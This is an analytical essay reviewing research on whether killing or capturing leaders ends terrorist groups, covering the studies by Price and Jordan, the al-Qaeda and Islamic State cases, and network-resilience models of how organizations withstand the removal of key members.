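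The variable *t* is much more likely to measure a group's age than the time since its last decapitation. Price adds a separate counter for the time since the last decapitation in a later model, which he would not need if *t* already measured it. He also describes the result as an age effect elsewhere. The abstract of his updated chapter, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation Tactics Against Terrorist Groups*, refers to the "age of the group", and he advises governments to strike early in a group's life in his policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* (2012).

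Even on that reading, the formula does not isolate the effect of losing a leader on an old group. Price describes an effect that shrinks every year after a decapitation, so he seems to be using the version of his model that counts a group as decapitated for the rest of its life. That version gives a group in its twentieth year a ratio of about 2 whether it lost its leader last month or seventeen years ago. Some of the decline with age may therefore come from groups that lost a leader when they were young and have since recovered.

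The formula also assumes that the exponent falls in a straight line. Extending that line to year forty gives a ratio of about 0.5, which would mean that losing a leader halves an old group's risk of ending. This resembles Jordan's claim that decapitation can strengthen older groups, but it isn't independent support for her claim because it comes from extending the line.

### Why age might matter

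Older groups have had more time to develop routines and prepare successors. Jordan argues that older groups tend to acquire administrative staff and settled rules, and Price cites similar work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. But some groups don't use that time to prepare. Guzmán had led the Shining Path through about twelve years of war when Peru captured him in 1992, and he had trained nobody to command in his absence.

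Groups may also gain local support as they age. Jordan's main example is Hamas, which ran schools, social services and religious institutions for Palestinians. In 2004, Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, and Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian legislative elections. Jordan argues that anger over such killings increased its support. The election is weak evidence for that, since voters had other reasons to choose Hamas, but it does show that Hamas had kept a large following. Hamas also had a well-developed hierarchy, so its survival cannot show whether support or routines mattered more.

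It is also possible that groups differ in strength from the start and the weak ones die first, so most old groups are strong even though no individual group has become tougher. An invented example shows how this could produce a pattern like Price's. Of 100 groups, 50 are fragile, with a 20% chance of ending each year, which rises to 80% in a year when they lose their leader. The other 50 are sturdy, with a 2% chance each year whether or not they lose their leader. No group changes type, and the table shows the groups still alive at each age if none has yet lost its leader.

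| Age | Fragile groups left | Sturdy groups left | Average risk with leader in place | Average risk after losing leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 11% | 41% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 41 | 4% | 11% | 2.7 |
| 20 | fewer than 1 | 33 | 2% | 3% | 1.4 |

None of the groups has changed, but a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that groups learn to survive without their leaders.

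Some of this sorting must happen in real data too, if groups differ in how well they can cope with losing a leader. Price's sample may understate it, because he generally left out groups with fewer than four attacks, many of which probably did not last long. The groups in his data that had ended lasted almost fourteen years on average, whereas the political scientist David Rapoport suggested that perhaps 90% of terrorist groups last less than a year. Price notes that Rapoport offered no evidence for this, but accepts that it could be true if one counts every group that carried out an attack or two.

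The explanations also differ in what they imply about when a government should strike. If groups build up routines or support over time, each year of delay makes a particular group harder to destroy. Delay has no such effect if age only reveals which groups were strong all along, though young groups would still be better targets on average because more of them are fragile.

### What evidence could separate the explanations?

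To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to measure routines and support directly in each year before a group lost its leader. If routines are the reason, an old group without a deputy or written rules should be about as vulnerable as a young one, and a young group that has them should be resilient. If support is the reason, a group that keeps its routines but loses local support should become easier to destroy. If age still predicted survival after accounting for both, that would suggest that older groups had been stronger from the beginning, although it could also mean that the measures were poor.

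Neither Price's article nor Jordan's summary contains such a test. Price accounts for allies, rivals, size, ideology, national income and type of government, but does not directly measure routines or local support. Jordan treats age and size as signs of bureaucracy, and religious or separatist aims as signs of support. Her results therefore fit her theory but do not show that bureaucracy or support protects older groups.

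A group that has replaced its founder has already survived at least one succession. If that experience protects older groups, losing a later leader should do less damage than losing the founder. Price could not establish any difference between the two, which counts slightly against the idea that groups learn from succession, but he may have had too little data to detect one.

### Disagreements over size and ideology

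Jordan and Price also disagree about the effect of size. Jordan found that groups with fewer than 100 members were vulnerable and that decapitation rarely worked against groups with more than 500. Among groups with 500 to 1,000 members, the collapse rate was 46% lower for those that had lost a leader than for those that had not. Price also expected small groups to be more vulnerable, because large ones have more resources to absorb a loss, but he tested size in three models and found no statistically significant difference in any of them.

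One reason may be how they grouped the data. Price used four size brackets from a RAND study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki. The second bracket, 100 to 999 members, contains 87 of his 207 groups, more than any other, and Jordan's threshold of 500 falls in the middle of it. If decapitation worked against groups of 200 but failed against groups of 800, Price would see only the average effect.

His raw counts also look closer to Jordan's findings than his conclusion suggests. The table shows how many groups of each kind had ended by 2008.

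| | Ended, among groups that lost a leader | Ended, among groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 members | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
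| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Right-wing | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

All but one of the smallest groups that lost a leader had ended. In that size bracket, the share of groups that had ended was 24 percentage points higher among those that lost a leader than among those that did not. The difference was 8 points in the next two brackets, and in the largest bracket, groups that lost a leader were slightly less likely to have ended. These figures don't account for how long each group lasted or for other differences between groups. Only 11 of the smallest groups never lost a leader, and only 6 of the largest lost one. With so few cases, Price could easily miss a real effect of size, so his result does not refute Jordan's.

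Jordan and Price seem to disagree more sharply about religious groups. Jordan found that these groups were resistant to decapitation, with a collapse rate 15% lower among those whose leaders had been targeted. Price writes that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. In his raw counts, however, 47% of the religious groups that had lost a leader had ended, compared with 64% of the nationalist groups.

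The figure of five is probably an interaction term, which measures how much more decapitation changes the risk of ending for one kind of group than for another. Price also reports that religious groups that had not lost a leader were almost 77% less likely to end than nationalist ones, which is a hazard ratio of about 0.23. Multiplying 0.23 by almost five gives a little over 1. On this reading, religious groups that lose a leader are about as likely to end as nationalist groups that lose one. Decapitation is also associated with a larger increase in the raw share of groups that ended among religious groups, from 24% to 47%, than among nationalist ones, from 61% to 64%.

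Jordan and Price still disagree about religious groups that had lost a leader, since Jordan found less collapse among them and Price found more. Part of the disagreement may come from how they categorized groups. Jordan could count a group as both religious and separatist, while Price gave each group a single label, although he acknowledges that Hamas, for example, is both nationalist and Islamist. A religious group with deep local roots might therefore be counted as religious in Jordan's data but as nationalist in Price's. The two datasets also cover different years, and Jordan's includes the removal of lieutenants.

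Price and Jordan also seem to have different kinds of religious group in mind. Price argues that religious leaders matter because they interpret the group's goals. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo and the Solar Temple, a sect that combined ideas about the Holy Grail with Egyptian beliefs about death. The Solar Temple ceased to exist after its leader killed himself, and few other people could have taught its doctrine after him. Jordan is thinking of movements whose religion was established in the community long before the group existed and does not depend on any one leader to pass it on. Both arguments are plausible for the groups they describe, which suggests that "religious" is too broad a category to predict much.

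### Al-Qaeda after bin Laden

Al-Qaeda was about 23 years old when American forces killed bin Laden in May 2011, counting from its founding in 1988. Jordan used this age and placed it among groups 21 to 30 years old, although her own rule was to count from a group's first terrorist activity. Accounts of al-Qaeda usually date its first attack to December 1992, when bombs exploded at hotels in Aden, Yemen. That would make it 18 when bin Laden died. For groups under 20, Jordan found decapitation 7% less effective than doing nothing, which is much less discouraging than her figure for groups aged 21 to 30. The lower age makes less difference to Price's formula, which gives a hazard ratio of about 2.4 at age 18 and 1.6 at 23.

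Jordan expected the killing to destabilize al-Qaeda temporarily at most. The group was old and religious, and she thought it probably had more than 500 members. She also expected its regional affiliates, which operated largely independently, to help it recover.

Price thought bin Laden's death would make al-Qaeda more likely to end, but by much less than if it had come in the group's early years. Price saw some signs of trouble in the group. Al-Qaeda took a month and a half to name Ayman al-Zawahiri as its new leader, which was odd for an organization that knew its leader was America's main target. Papers from bin Laden's house indicated that he had still been closely involved in planning attacks, and al-Zawahiri was thought to lack his charisma.

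Al-Qaeda has outlived both Osama bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri. An American drone strike killed al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022, and Sayf al-Adl has since become the group's de facto leader. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which draws on information up to mid-December 2025, describes the leadership as cohesive but isolated, with continuing discontent among ordinary members over al-Adl. The group still wanted to carry out spectacular attacks abroad. The affiliate in Yemen seemed to be claiming more of the network's ideological and operational leadership, partly because al-Qaeda's leaders were isolated.

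The monitors' next report, dated August 10, 2026, has similar findings. According to a summary in Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the senior leaders remained marginalized, and it was unclear whether they could mount attacks abroad. Al-Qaeda's strength in Afghanistan had not changed.

Al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, JNIM, was doing far better. In April 2026 it launched an offensive across Mali with Tuareg separatists. The offensive helped to retake the northern town of Kidal, and a suicide car bomb killed Mali's defence minister, according to BolNews' *UN Report*. Al-Qaeda's senior leadership still has some connection to this success. *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, notes that the UN monitors traced a $50 million ransom from JNIM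 to those leaders.

Jordan was right that al-Qaeda would survive, but its survival is also consistent with Price's findings. If al-Qaeda had otherwise faced a 5% risk of ending in a given year, a hazard ratio of 1.6 would have raised that risk only to about 8%. The case also does not show that age protected the organization. Its oldest part, the central leadership, is now the weak part, while JNIM was formed only in 2017, through a merger of several older groups.

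The Islamic State shows that an organization of about the same age can still suffer from losing leaders. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, took that name in 2004. Chu Hai College reports that the UN monitors found the Islamic State at a "lower ebb" in 2026, and attributes this to sustained counterterrorism pressure and the loss of leaders, including a deputy leader killed that May. Like al-Qaeda, the Islamic State has been weakened but still exists.

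## Is a hierarchy easier to destroy than a network?

Many scholars expect decapitation to work better against a hierarchy than against a decentralized group, because a hierarchy has a top leader to remove. Few studies have tested this, mainly because outsiders can rarely find out how a secret organization works. Price thinks it is often impossible to verify whether a terrorist group is hierarchical or decentralized, so he instead recorded whether each group had one leader or several. He admits this measure is weak, and he found that it had no significant effect on survival. This result provides little evidence about hierarchy, because co-leaders can run a strict chain of command, and a single leader can head a group whose cells don't follow his orders.

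Groups are hard to classify even when good information exists. Jackson (2006), in *Groups, Networks, or Movements*, notes that analysts may treat al-Qaeda as a defined group or as a movement, and that the choice changes where they think its boundaries lie. According to Price, Jackson would rather examine the number and quality of a group's command links than label it. Logan (2020), in *From Simple to Sophisticated*, found that organization in terrorist groups has several dimensions, so a single scale from hierarchy to network will lose information. Helfstein (2009), in *Governance of Terror*, argues that a preoccupation with networks has led scholars to forget that terrorist groups face the same bureaucratic pressures as other organizations.

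### Sorting groups by structure

In one of the larger attempts at classification, *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, Kilberg (2012) coded 246 groups (254 in the abstract) that were active between 1970 and 2007 and had each carried out at least ten attacks. He recorded whether each group had a recognizable leader or council, whether it had a specialized unit such as a political wing or a bomb-making centre, and whether a central executive coordinated its actions. The answers fell into four patterns.

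| Structure | Leader | Specialized units | Central command | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | No | No | Earth Liberation Front, Animal Liberation Front |
| All-channel | Yes | No | No | Weather Underground, al-Qaeda after 2001 |
| Hub-and-spoke | Yes | Yes | No | Shining Path, al-Qaeda before 2001 |
| Bureaucracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hezbollah, Irish Republican Army |

A "market" here is a collection of people who commit attacks under a shared name and have little else in common. Some of Kilberg's other classifications are open to dispute, such as listing the Muslim Brotherhood as an all-channel network although it has long had a supreme guide and a governing bureau. Mistakes like this would make any comparison between the four types less reliable.

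Kilberg studied which structures groups adopt, not how long the groups last. He found bureaucracies more often in poor, unfree and unstable countries, and looser groups more often in rich, stable democracies. For state-sponsored groups, the odds of being a loose "market" rather than a bureaucracy were about an eighth of those for other groups. Kilberg infers that well-funded police forces break up hierarchies while looser groups survive. But the same pattern would appear if groups in rich countries chose loose structures from the start, or never grew large enough to need departments.

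Kilberg illustrates the weakness of a hierarchy with a scene from the film *The Battle of Algiers*. A French colonel sketches the pyramid of cells that make up Algeria's National Liberation Front, and his soldiers then identify and destroy its leadership. Kilberg argues that they would have had far more trouble with cells that made their own decisions. He may be right, but the Front fought on elsewhere after the French broke its organization in the capital in 1957, and Algeria became independent in 1962.

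### Which structures last longer?

*Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership* (Rowlands and Kilberg, 2011), a working paper that uses much the same coding, is the closest thing to a direct test. It covers 249 groups, of which 170 ended between 1970 and 2007. The average risk of ending was about 4.5% a year. The yearly risk was nearly five percentage points higher for market and all-channel groups than for hub-and-spoke groups and bureaucracies.

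Over several years, a gap of that size has a large effect on survival. If centralized groups had a 3% risk of ending each year and decentralized groups had an 8% risk, about 74% of the centralized groups would survive for ten years, compared with 43% of the decentralized ones.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if networks were especially hard to destroy. However, the comparison includes groups that ended for any reason, including exhaustion and internal quarrels, and cause and effect may be reversed. A group needs time to build departments and a central command, so groups that end early rarely become bureaucracies. A loose group may also appear to end when its members have only started using another name. In the same model, age made no difference to a group's risk of ending and larger groups were more likely to end, and both results fit poorly with earlier research.

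Rowlands and Kilberg then tested whether losing a leader led to a group's end, and whether the effect depended on the group's structure. They found no reliable effect for any of the four types. Except for market groups, groups that had lost a leader were generally less likely to end in the next two years than other groups. The risk of ending rose from 4.5% to 8.3% when a group had lost both its leader and a senior commander, but with so few cases, chance could explain the rise. Capturing a senior figure from an all-channel group seemed to matter, but one organization, the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, accounted for the whole effect.

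These findings are evidence against a very large difference between hierarchies and networks, but leadership losses were too rare in the data to rule out a moderate one. For some types of loss, every case had the same outcome, so the model could not estimate their effect.

The number of attacks after a leader's removal varied more clearly with structure. Attacks by hub-and-spoke groups fell the most, in some cases by almost 90%, in the year after a leader's capture, killing or exile. Bureaucracies showed no reliable change after a leader's capture or exile. All-channel groups carried out 2.8 times as many attacks as expected in the year after their leader was killed, which Rowlands and Kilberg interpret as reprisals by cells that did not need central direction.

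They attribute the hub-and-spoke result to the leader coordinating the whole organization with no chain of command beneath him to supply a successor. A bureaucracy also depends on its centre, but it can promote a successor. If that is right, the most vulnerable structure is one that Arquilla and Ronfeldt classify as a network.

Other estimates in the paper are hard to believe. Attacks by bureaucracies reportedly fell by almost 95% after a leader died naturally or by accident, although bureaucracies seemed to cope well with arrests. The paper also reports what happened when market groups lost leaders, even though its example of a market, the Earth Liberation Front, has no formal leadership. The paper sorts a small number of events by structure, rank and method of removal, which leaves few cases of each kind, so one or two groups can produce an extreme estimate.

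### Why some hierarchies survive

Jordan (2014) argues in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* that a group's ability to outlive its leader depends on bureaucratization and communal support. The ability to promote a successor is central to this explanation.

Jordan, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, treats a hierarchy of authority as part of bureaucratization. When the leader dies, the members know who is next in line. The departments that handle money or training can carry on in the meantime, and the successor inherits working procedures. On this view, a hierarchy can survive because of its structure, provided its posts exist independently of the people who fill them.

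Communal support comes from sympathizers outside the organization, who provide recruits, money, information and places to hide that the group can use to rebuild. They may also keep a religious or separatist cause alive, whereas the doctrine of a small Marxist or fascist group may have no followers outside the group. Jordan's 2019 book treats ideology as a third factor, separate from communal support.

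Jordan also thinks that decentralized organizations are hard to destabilize, and that the toughest groups combine a hierarchy at the top with decentralized units below. Her examples are Hamas, with its bureaucratic leadership and local networks, and al-Qaeda, with its central administration and largely independent affiliates. If both bureaucracy and decentralization protect a group, the theory risks fitting almost any group that survives. But it still clearly predicts that a group in which one person gives all the orders, with no deputies, rules or popular following, is very likely to collapse when that person goes.

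### Concentrated authority and replaceable leaders

An organization can have concentrated authority without a replaceable leader, or the reverse, and much of the confusion about hierarchies comes from treating these two properties as one. Authority is concentrated when one person or a small group makes the important decisions. A leader is replaceable when someone else can take over the role and the members will accept that person.

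| | Leader hard to replace | Leader easy to replace, or none needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated authority** | Aum Shinrikyo under Asahara | Islamic State of Iraq after 2006 |
| **Dispersed authority** | Al-Qaeda in bin Laden's last years | Earth Liberation Front |

Asahara invented Aum Shinrikyo's doctrine and directed its attacks, and nobody else could claim his spiritual standing. Price notes that the group's membership fell by more than 90% during the 1990s. The Islamic State of Iraq also had a single recognized leader, but it had set out the qualifications a successor would need.

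Bin Laden's al-Qaeda shows that dispersing authority does not make a leader replaceable. Its affiliates ran their own campaigns and kept going after his death. Yet his successor, al-Zawahiri, struggled to inspire the same allegiance, according to Colin Clarke, a terrorism researcher who contributed to the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues. Clarke wonders whether bin Laden, had he lived, could have prevented the split that produced the Islamic State. The Earth Liberation Front, by contrast, has no leader to replace, because separate cells of activists can commit sabotage under its name without anyone's permission.

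Freeman thinks decentralization reduces a leader's importance even more than bureaucratization does, because a bureaucracy keeps central control and only divides it among several officials. That seems right, but an organization that no longer needs its leader may also have become much worse at achieving its aims.

### What a network gives up

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro has examined the trade-off between secrecy and control in secret organizations. It arises because leaders and the people who carry out attacks often want different things. A cell may waste money, for instance, or attack people whose support the leader hopes to win. Price cites Shapiro's argument that lower-ranking members are less committed to a group's goals than its leaders are.

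To keep cells from acting on their own, the leader needs reports, accounts and regular messages, any of which the police may obtain. If he cuts contact to protect the group, the cells are free to do as they like. The Basque separatist group ETA shows how reluctant leaders can be to give up control. Spanish and French police used its internal documents to carry out a series of damaging raids, yet when French police captured one of its top leaders in 1987, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

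A group that becomes a network still faces a trade-off between coordination and security. An all-channel network needs rapid communication among many members, which gives the police more to intercept. A market avoids that danger because its cells barely coordinate, but Kilberg warns that they may then drift from the group's goals and even harm its cause.

Johnston answers the objection that decapitation only leaves scattered cells behind by arguing that such cells may be hard to find but struggle to mount large operations. Wong, Jung and Heger (2012), in *Organizing for Resistance*, likewise argue that centralization and specialization are necessary, but not sufficient, for large-scale, sustained violence.

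The data on structure support the same conclusion. Kilberg found that groups whose first attacks targeted police and the military were less likely to be organized as markets. Rowlands and Kilberg estimated that market groups carried out only 64% as many attacks as more centralized ones. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones made a broader case in a 2008 article on the dangers of illicit networks, and suggested in its subtitle that al-Qaeda "may be less threatening than many think". Price cites the article to support the view that secrecy damages an organization's learning, performance and decision-making.

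All of this concerns what networks can accomplish, not whether they survive. A loose group may last for decades because it does too little to provoke a serious crackdown.

### Traffickers and leaderless jihad

The Colombian drug trade is the best-known example of a network that adapted to the loss of its leaders. The political scientist Michael Kenney, whom Rowlands and Kilberg quote, describes American drug officials boasting that the days of the cartels were over. Kenney replies that those days never really began, because the traffickers never formed the unified organizations that the word "cartel" suggests. After the arrests and killings of the 1990s, the industry became more diffuse, and smaller networks carried out the work.

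This is strong evidence that a trade can survive the destruction of its leading firms, but weaker evidence that a particular organization can survive by being a network, since the Medellín cartel itself did not last. Traffickers also have an easier task than insurgents. A small smuggling ring profits from each shipment whether or not other rings succeed, and it does not need to agree with them about anything. An insurgent cell that wants to overthrow a government gains little by acting alone. The drug trade rarely requires large, coordinated operations, so Kenney's evidence is compatible with the claim that networks are bad at them.

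Scholars of al-Qaeda similarly disagreed about how much the movement still depended on its centre. In *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), the psychiatrist Marc Sageman argued that the main threat now came from local groups that formed on their own and took inspiration rather than orders from al-Qaeda. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, replied that the central leadership was still directing operations and remained dangerous.

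The papers from bin Laden's house indicated that he was still involved in planning attacks, which gave considerable support to Hoffman's view. Clarke notes in the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues that some analysts had dismissed bin Laden as isolated and irrelevant. But a leader's letters do not prove that his followers carried out his wishes. Clarke thinks that al-Qaeda's structure limited bin Laden's control and that his death had little effect on affiliates such as those in the Sahel.

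The two positions partly concern different levels of the organization. Valens Global's *How Al-Qaeda Works* describes al-Qaeda's early principle as "centralization of decision and decentralization of execution". Senior leaders set the strategy, and commanders further down decided how to carry it out. Losing Afghanistan as a safe haven after 2001 and adding affiliates then changed the structure. Clarke also cites research on the middle managers who connected al-Qaeda's top and bottom. If that research is correct, losing several of those managers could do more damage than losing a leader whose instructions they were already free to interpret.

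### The Islamic State

The Islamic State and its forerunner, al-Qaeda in Iraq, have repeatedly lost leaders but kept a central command. Whiteside, in the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, says that no group has faced more leadership targeting. The table lists the top leaders the group lost from 2006 to early 2022.

| Leader | Died | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi | June 2006 | A new political structure and rules for succession |
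| Abu Umar al-Baghdadi | April 2010 | Recovery, expansion into Syria and a declared caliphate in 2014 |
| Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | October 2019 | A successor whose real name the group kept secret |
| Abu Ibrahim al-Qurashi | February 2022 | Another successor |

Whiteside argues that al-Zarqawi's death helped the movement. Al-Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner from Jordan, while Abu Umar, who took over the political leadership, was an Iraqi veteran of the group and a low-profile bureaucrat. The more structured Islamic State of Iraq replaced the Mujahidin Shura Council, a loose front of like-minded factions. The group also began to choose leaders by fixed criteria. Abu Umar had been a preacher, claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe, and had served in al-Zarqawi's early organization. His successor, Abu Bakr, met the same requirements and was just as little known when the group chose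 him.

These rules attached authority to the post instead of the person. The Islamic State took this furthest in 2019, when it announced a new caliph under an assumed name and expected followers to swear loyalty to a man they could not identify. The United States later identified him and, hoping to discredit him, released reports from his earlier interrogation in detention. But the reports also supported the group's claims about his religious training and long membership. None of the group's provinces outside Iraq and Syria renounced its allegiance after the change of leader.

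The case fits Jordan's theory well and is a clear counterexample to the idea that an organization with a recognized leader must fall when it loses that leader. It is less certain that al-Zarqawi's death caused the reforms. The Mujahidin Shura Council was formed in January 2006, five months before he died, so the move towards a broader Iraqi organization had already begun. His death may have sped up that move or merely removed an obstacle to it.

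Bad data could easily have made the killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, look like a success. Jordan's book, which relies on the Global Terrorism Database, lists 68 attacks by the group in 2005 and only 5 in 2006, the year he died. But Whiteside collected 1,104 statements that the movement issued in 2006 and 932 from 2007, and over 90% of them claimed one or more attacks, so the real totals must have been in the thousands. The American military was also close to giving up Anbar province to the group in late 2006, which would be hard to explain if the group had carried out only five attacks that year. Rowlands and Kilberg used the same database to count attacks, so some of their estimates may have similar errors, especially for groups fighting in civil wars.

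The movement suffered two severe declines, but neither began with the loss of its top leader. From late 2006, Sunni tribes in Anbar turned against it, and in 2007 the United States sent more troops to Iraq. The movement lost most of its ground over the next two years while Abu Umar remained in charge. It recovered after his death, helped by the American withdrawal and the civil war in Syria.

The second decline was the destruction of the caliphate. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017, a Kurdish-led force captured Raqqa that October, and the group's last village in Syria fell in March 2019. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi led the group throughout and died in an American raid seven months later, so his death cannot have caused the collapse. The territory had given the group taxes, oil, conscripts and a safe place to plan attacks, so losing it directly explains much of the group's fall from governing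 cities to hiding in the desert.

This sequence doesn't allow an exact estimate of how much the loss of leaders contributed to the Islamic State's decline. The campaign that retook the cities also killed many senior figures, including its chief spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, in 2016, and those deaths may have made the territory harder to defend. The effects of later losses are also difficult to judge. IPS's *Decapitating Terrorist Organisations Won't End Terror* (2022) called the killing of Abu Ibrahim al-Qurashi a "modest setback" for jihadist groups, but this was an opinion written within weeks of the raid. The UN monitors' 2026 finding that the loss of leaders had helped to weaken the Islamic State is better informed, but it describes an organization that had already lost its caliphate and may have had fewer experienced people left to promote.

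## What happens to a network when its best-connected members are removed?

A courier or an accountant who gives no orders can be the only connection between two halves of an organization, and the police could do more damage by arresting that person than by arresting its best-known figure. Network researchers look for such people by drawing the organization with points for members and lines for the connections between them, then working out what happens when they delete some of the points.

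Each point, or node, is a person. A link is a connection between two nodes, such as regular phone calls or a crime committed together. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Its betweenness measures how many of the shortest routes between other pairs of nodes pass through it. The courier may have a degree of only two, but his betweenness is very high if every message between the two halves goes through him.

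The largest connected component is the biggest set of nodes that can all reach one another, directly or through others. Its share of the whole network is perhaps the simplest indicator of resilience, according to Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks*.

### A star and a ring

In a star network of ten people, the hub at the centre has a degree of nine and everyone else has a degree of one. The outer members form 36 pairs, and each pair is connected only through the hub, so removing the hub leaves nine isolated people.

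Now suppose the same ten people form a ring in which each has two neighbours. Removing any one of them leaves a line of nine who can all still reach one another, but a message between the most distant pair takes eight steps instead of five. A second removal usually splits the line in two. If the two lost members were on opposite sides of the ring, two separate groups of four remain.

The star breaks apart only if the attacker removes its central member. An attacker who picks a member at random has a nine in ten chance of removing an outer one, which leaves the other nine connected.

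### Random losses and targeted attacks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found the same contrast in much larger networks. They generated two networks by computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so the average degree was four. In one network they placed the links at random, which gave most nodes a degree close to four. They built the other by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This gives a few nodes very high degrees and most nodes low ones, a pattern physicists call scale-free.

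They then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When they removed 5% of the scale-free network at random, the average did not change, because most of the lost nodes had few links. When they removed the best-connected 5%, the average doubled. The scale-free network broke into many small pieces once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. In the random network, the average was about the same whether they removed the best-connected nodes or random ones.

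Albert and her colleagues repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the distances between nodes, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. Removing roughly the best-connected 3% broke the network into disconnected pieces. This counts against the common belief, which they mention, that attacks on distributed networks are less likely to succeed.

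### How many nodes can a network lose?

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, give a condition for a network to have a large connected component, meaning one that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. If ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees, the condition is

*κ* = ⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩ > 2

The reason is that a path following a link to a person can continue only if that person has at least one other link, so people reached this way must have more than two links on average. Their average is higher than the ordinary mean degree because someone with twenty links is twenty times as likely to be at the end of a given link as someone with one. The ratio *κ* is this average, with each person weighted by degree.

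Random removals take away people and also some of the links of those who remain. The large component disappears once the share of nodes removed reaches

*p*c = 1 − 1/(*κ* − 1)

where *κ* is the ratio before the removals began. In a network with random links and a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so *κ* is 5 and the threshold is 75%. Police who arrested members of such a network at random would have to catch three-quarters of them to break it into small fragments.

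In an invented network with the same mean degree, nine-tenths of the members have 2 links each and one-tenth, the hubs, have 22. The mean squared degree is 52, so *κ* is 13 and the threshold for random removal rises to about 92%. But the hubs hold 55% of the link ends. If the police arrest only the hubs, each remaining member has a 45% chance of keeping each of his two links, and *κ* drops to 1.45.

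| | Links placed at random | One-tenth of members are hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 4 | 4 |
| *κ* before any removal | 5 | 13 |
| Random removals needed to break it up | 75% | 92% |
| *κ* after losing the best-connected tenth | 3.6 | 1.45 |
| Result of that loss | Still has a large component | Breaks into small pieces |

The hubs help the network survive random failures but make it much more vulnerable to an attacker who knows which nodes to remove. Cohen and his colleagues estimated that the Internet would keep a large connected component until random failures had destroyed more than 99% of its nodes.

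These formulas apply to large networks whose members are linked at random, so they do not describe the ten-person star or ring. They fit a clandestine group only roughly, since its links often follow family, friendship or time together in prison. In a follow-up paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen and his colleagues found that targeted removals become disruptive even before they reach the threshold at which the network breaks up.

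Even with a perfect map, the best targets are hard to find. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), checking every combination of nodes in a network of only 50 would mean testing about 10¹⁵ combinations. Analysts therefore usually rank people by degree, betweenness or a similar measure and delete them in that order. In simulations, *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) found that when the order was close to ideal, the large component vanished abruptly, in networks with very different distributions of links. An attacker who judged progress only by the size of that component might therefore give up shortly before it collapsed.

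### Critical members in networks without leaders

None of these calculations uses rank. A network that is decentralized in the sense of having no chain of command can still have a hub, a person whose loss would split it, and its members may not know who that person is.

Real networks vary widely in how much they depend on a few people. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* found that removing about 2% of the people in that network would disrupt it. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examined a dark web child abuse forum that the same force raided between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4% of its users shared relevant content, and the police would have had to target about 60% of this core to break its connections completely. Their arrests did about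 as much damage to the network as random losses would have.

### When the network repairs itself

The discussion so far has left out the replacement of missing nodes. In a real organization, the people who worked with an arrested supplier look for another one. Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated this process in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), which Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarizes. The journalist Bloemink (2024) writes that the Dutch police had asked Sloot to model illegal cannabis growing, and that he doubted the usual assumption that a network collapses once its boss is in prison.

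Duijn and his colleagues mapped a Dutch criminal network involved in several markets by combining police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012, including reports from informants, with arrest records from the same region. They then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis, who numbered 793 according to *Drug supply networks*, a systematic review of research on trafficking. They divided the business into 21 roles, including financing, building the plantation, tampering with the electricity supply, cutting the plants and selling to coffee shops.

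They compared five ways of choosing whom to remove:

- at random
- by degree
- by betweenness
- by role, going after people whose skills the business needed
- by role and degree together

After each removal, the missing person's contacts looked for a replacement through their own connections. The simulation used three rules for this search: the contacts chose at random, preferred somebody close to them in the network, or preferred somebody with many links.

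No strategy disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases the network became more efficient after the attack. Public Safety Canada attributes this to slack in the original network, which had never needed to work efficiently until the loss of members forced it to reorganize. Many roles were also common and well connected, so replacements were easy to find. Coordinators, owners of growing-equipment shops, and specialists such as those who tampered with the electricity were more promising targets.

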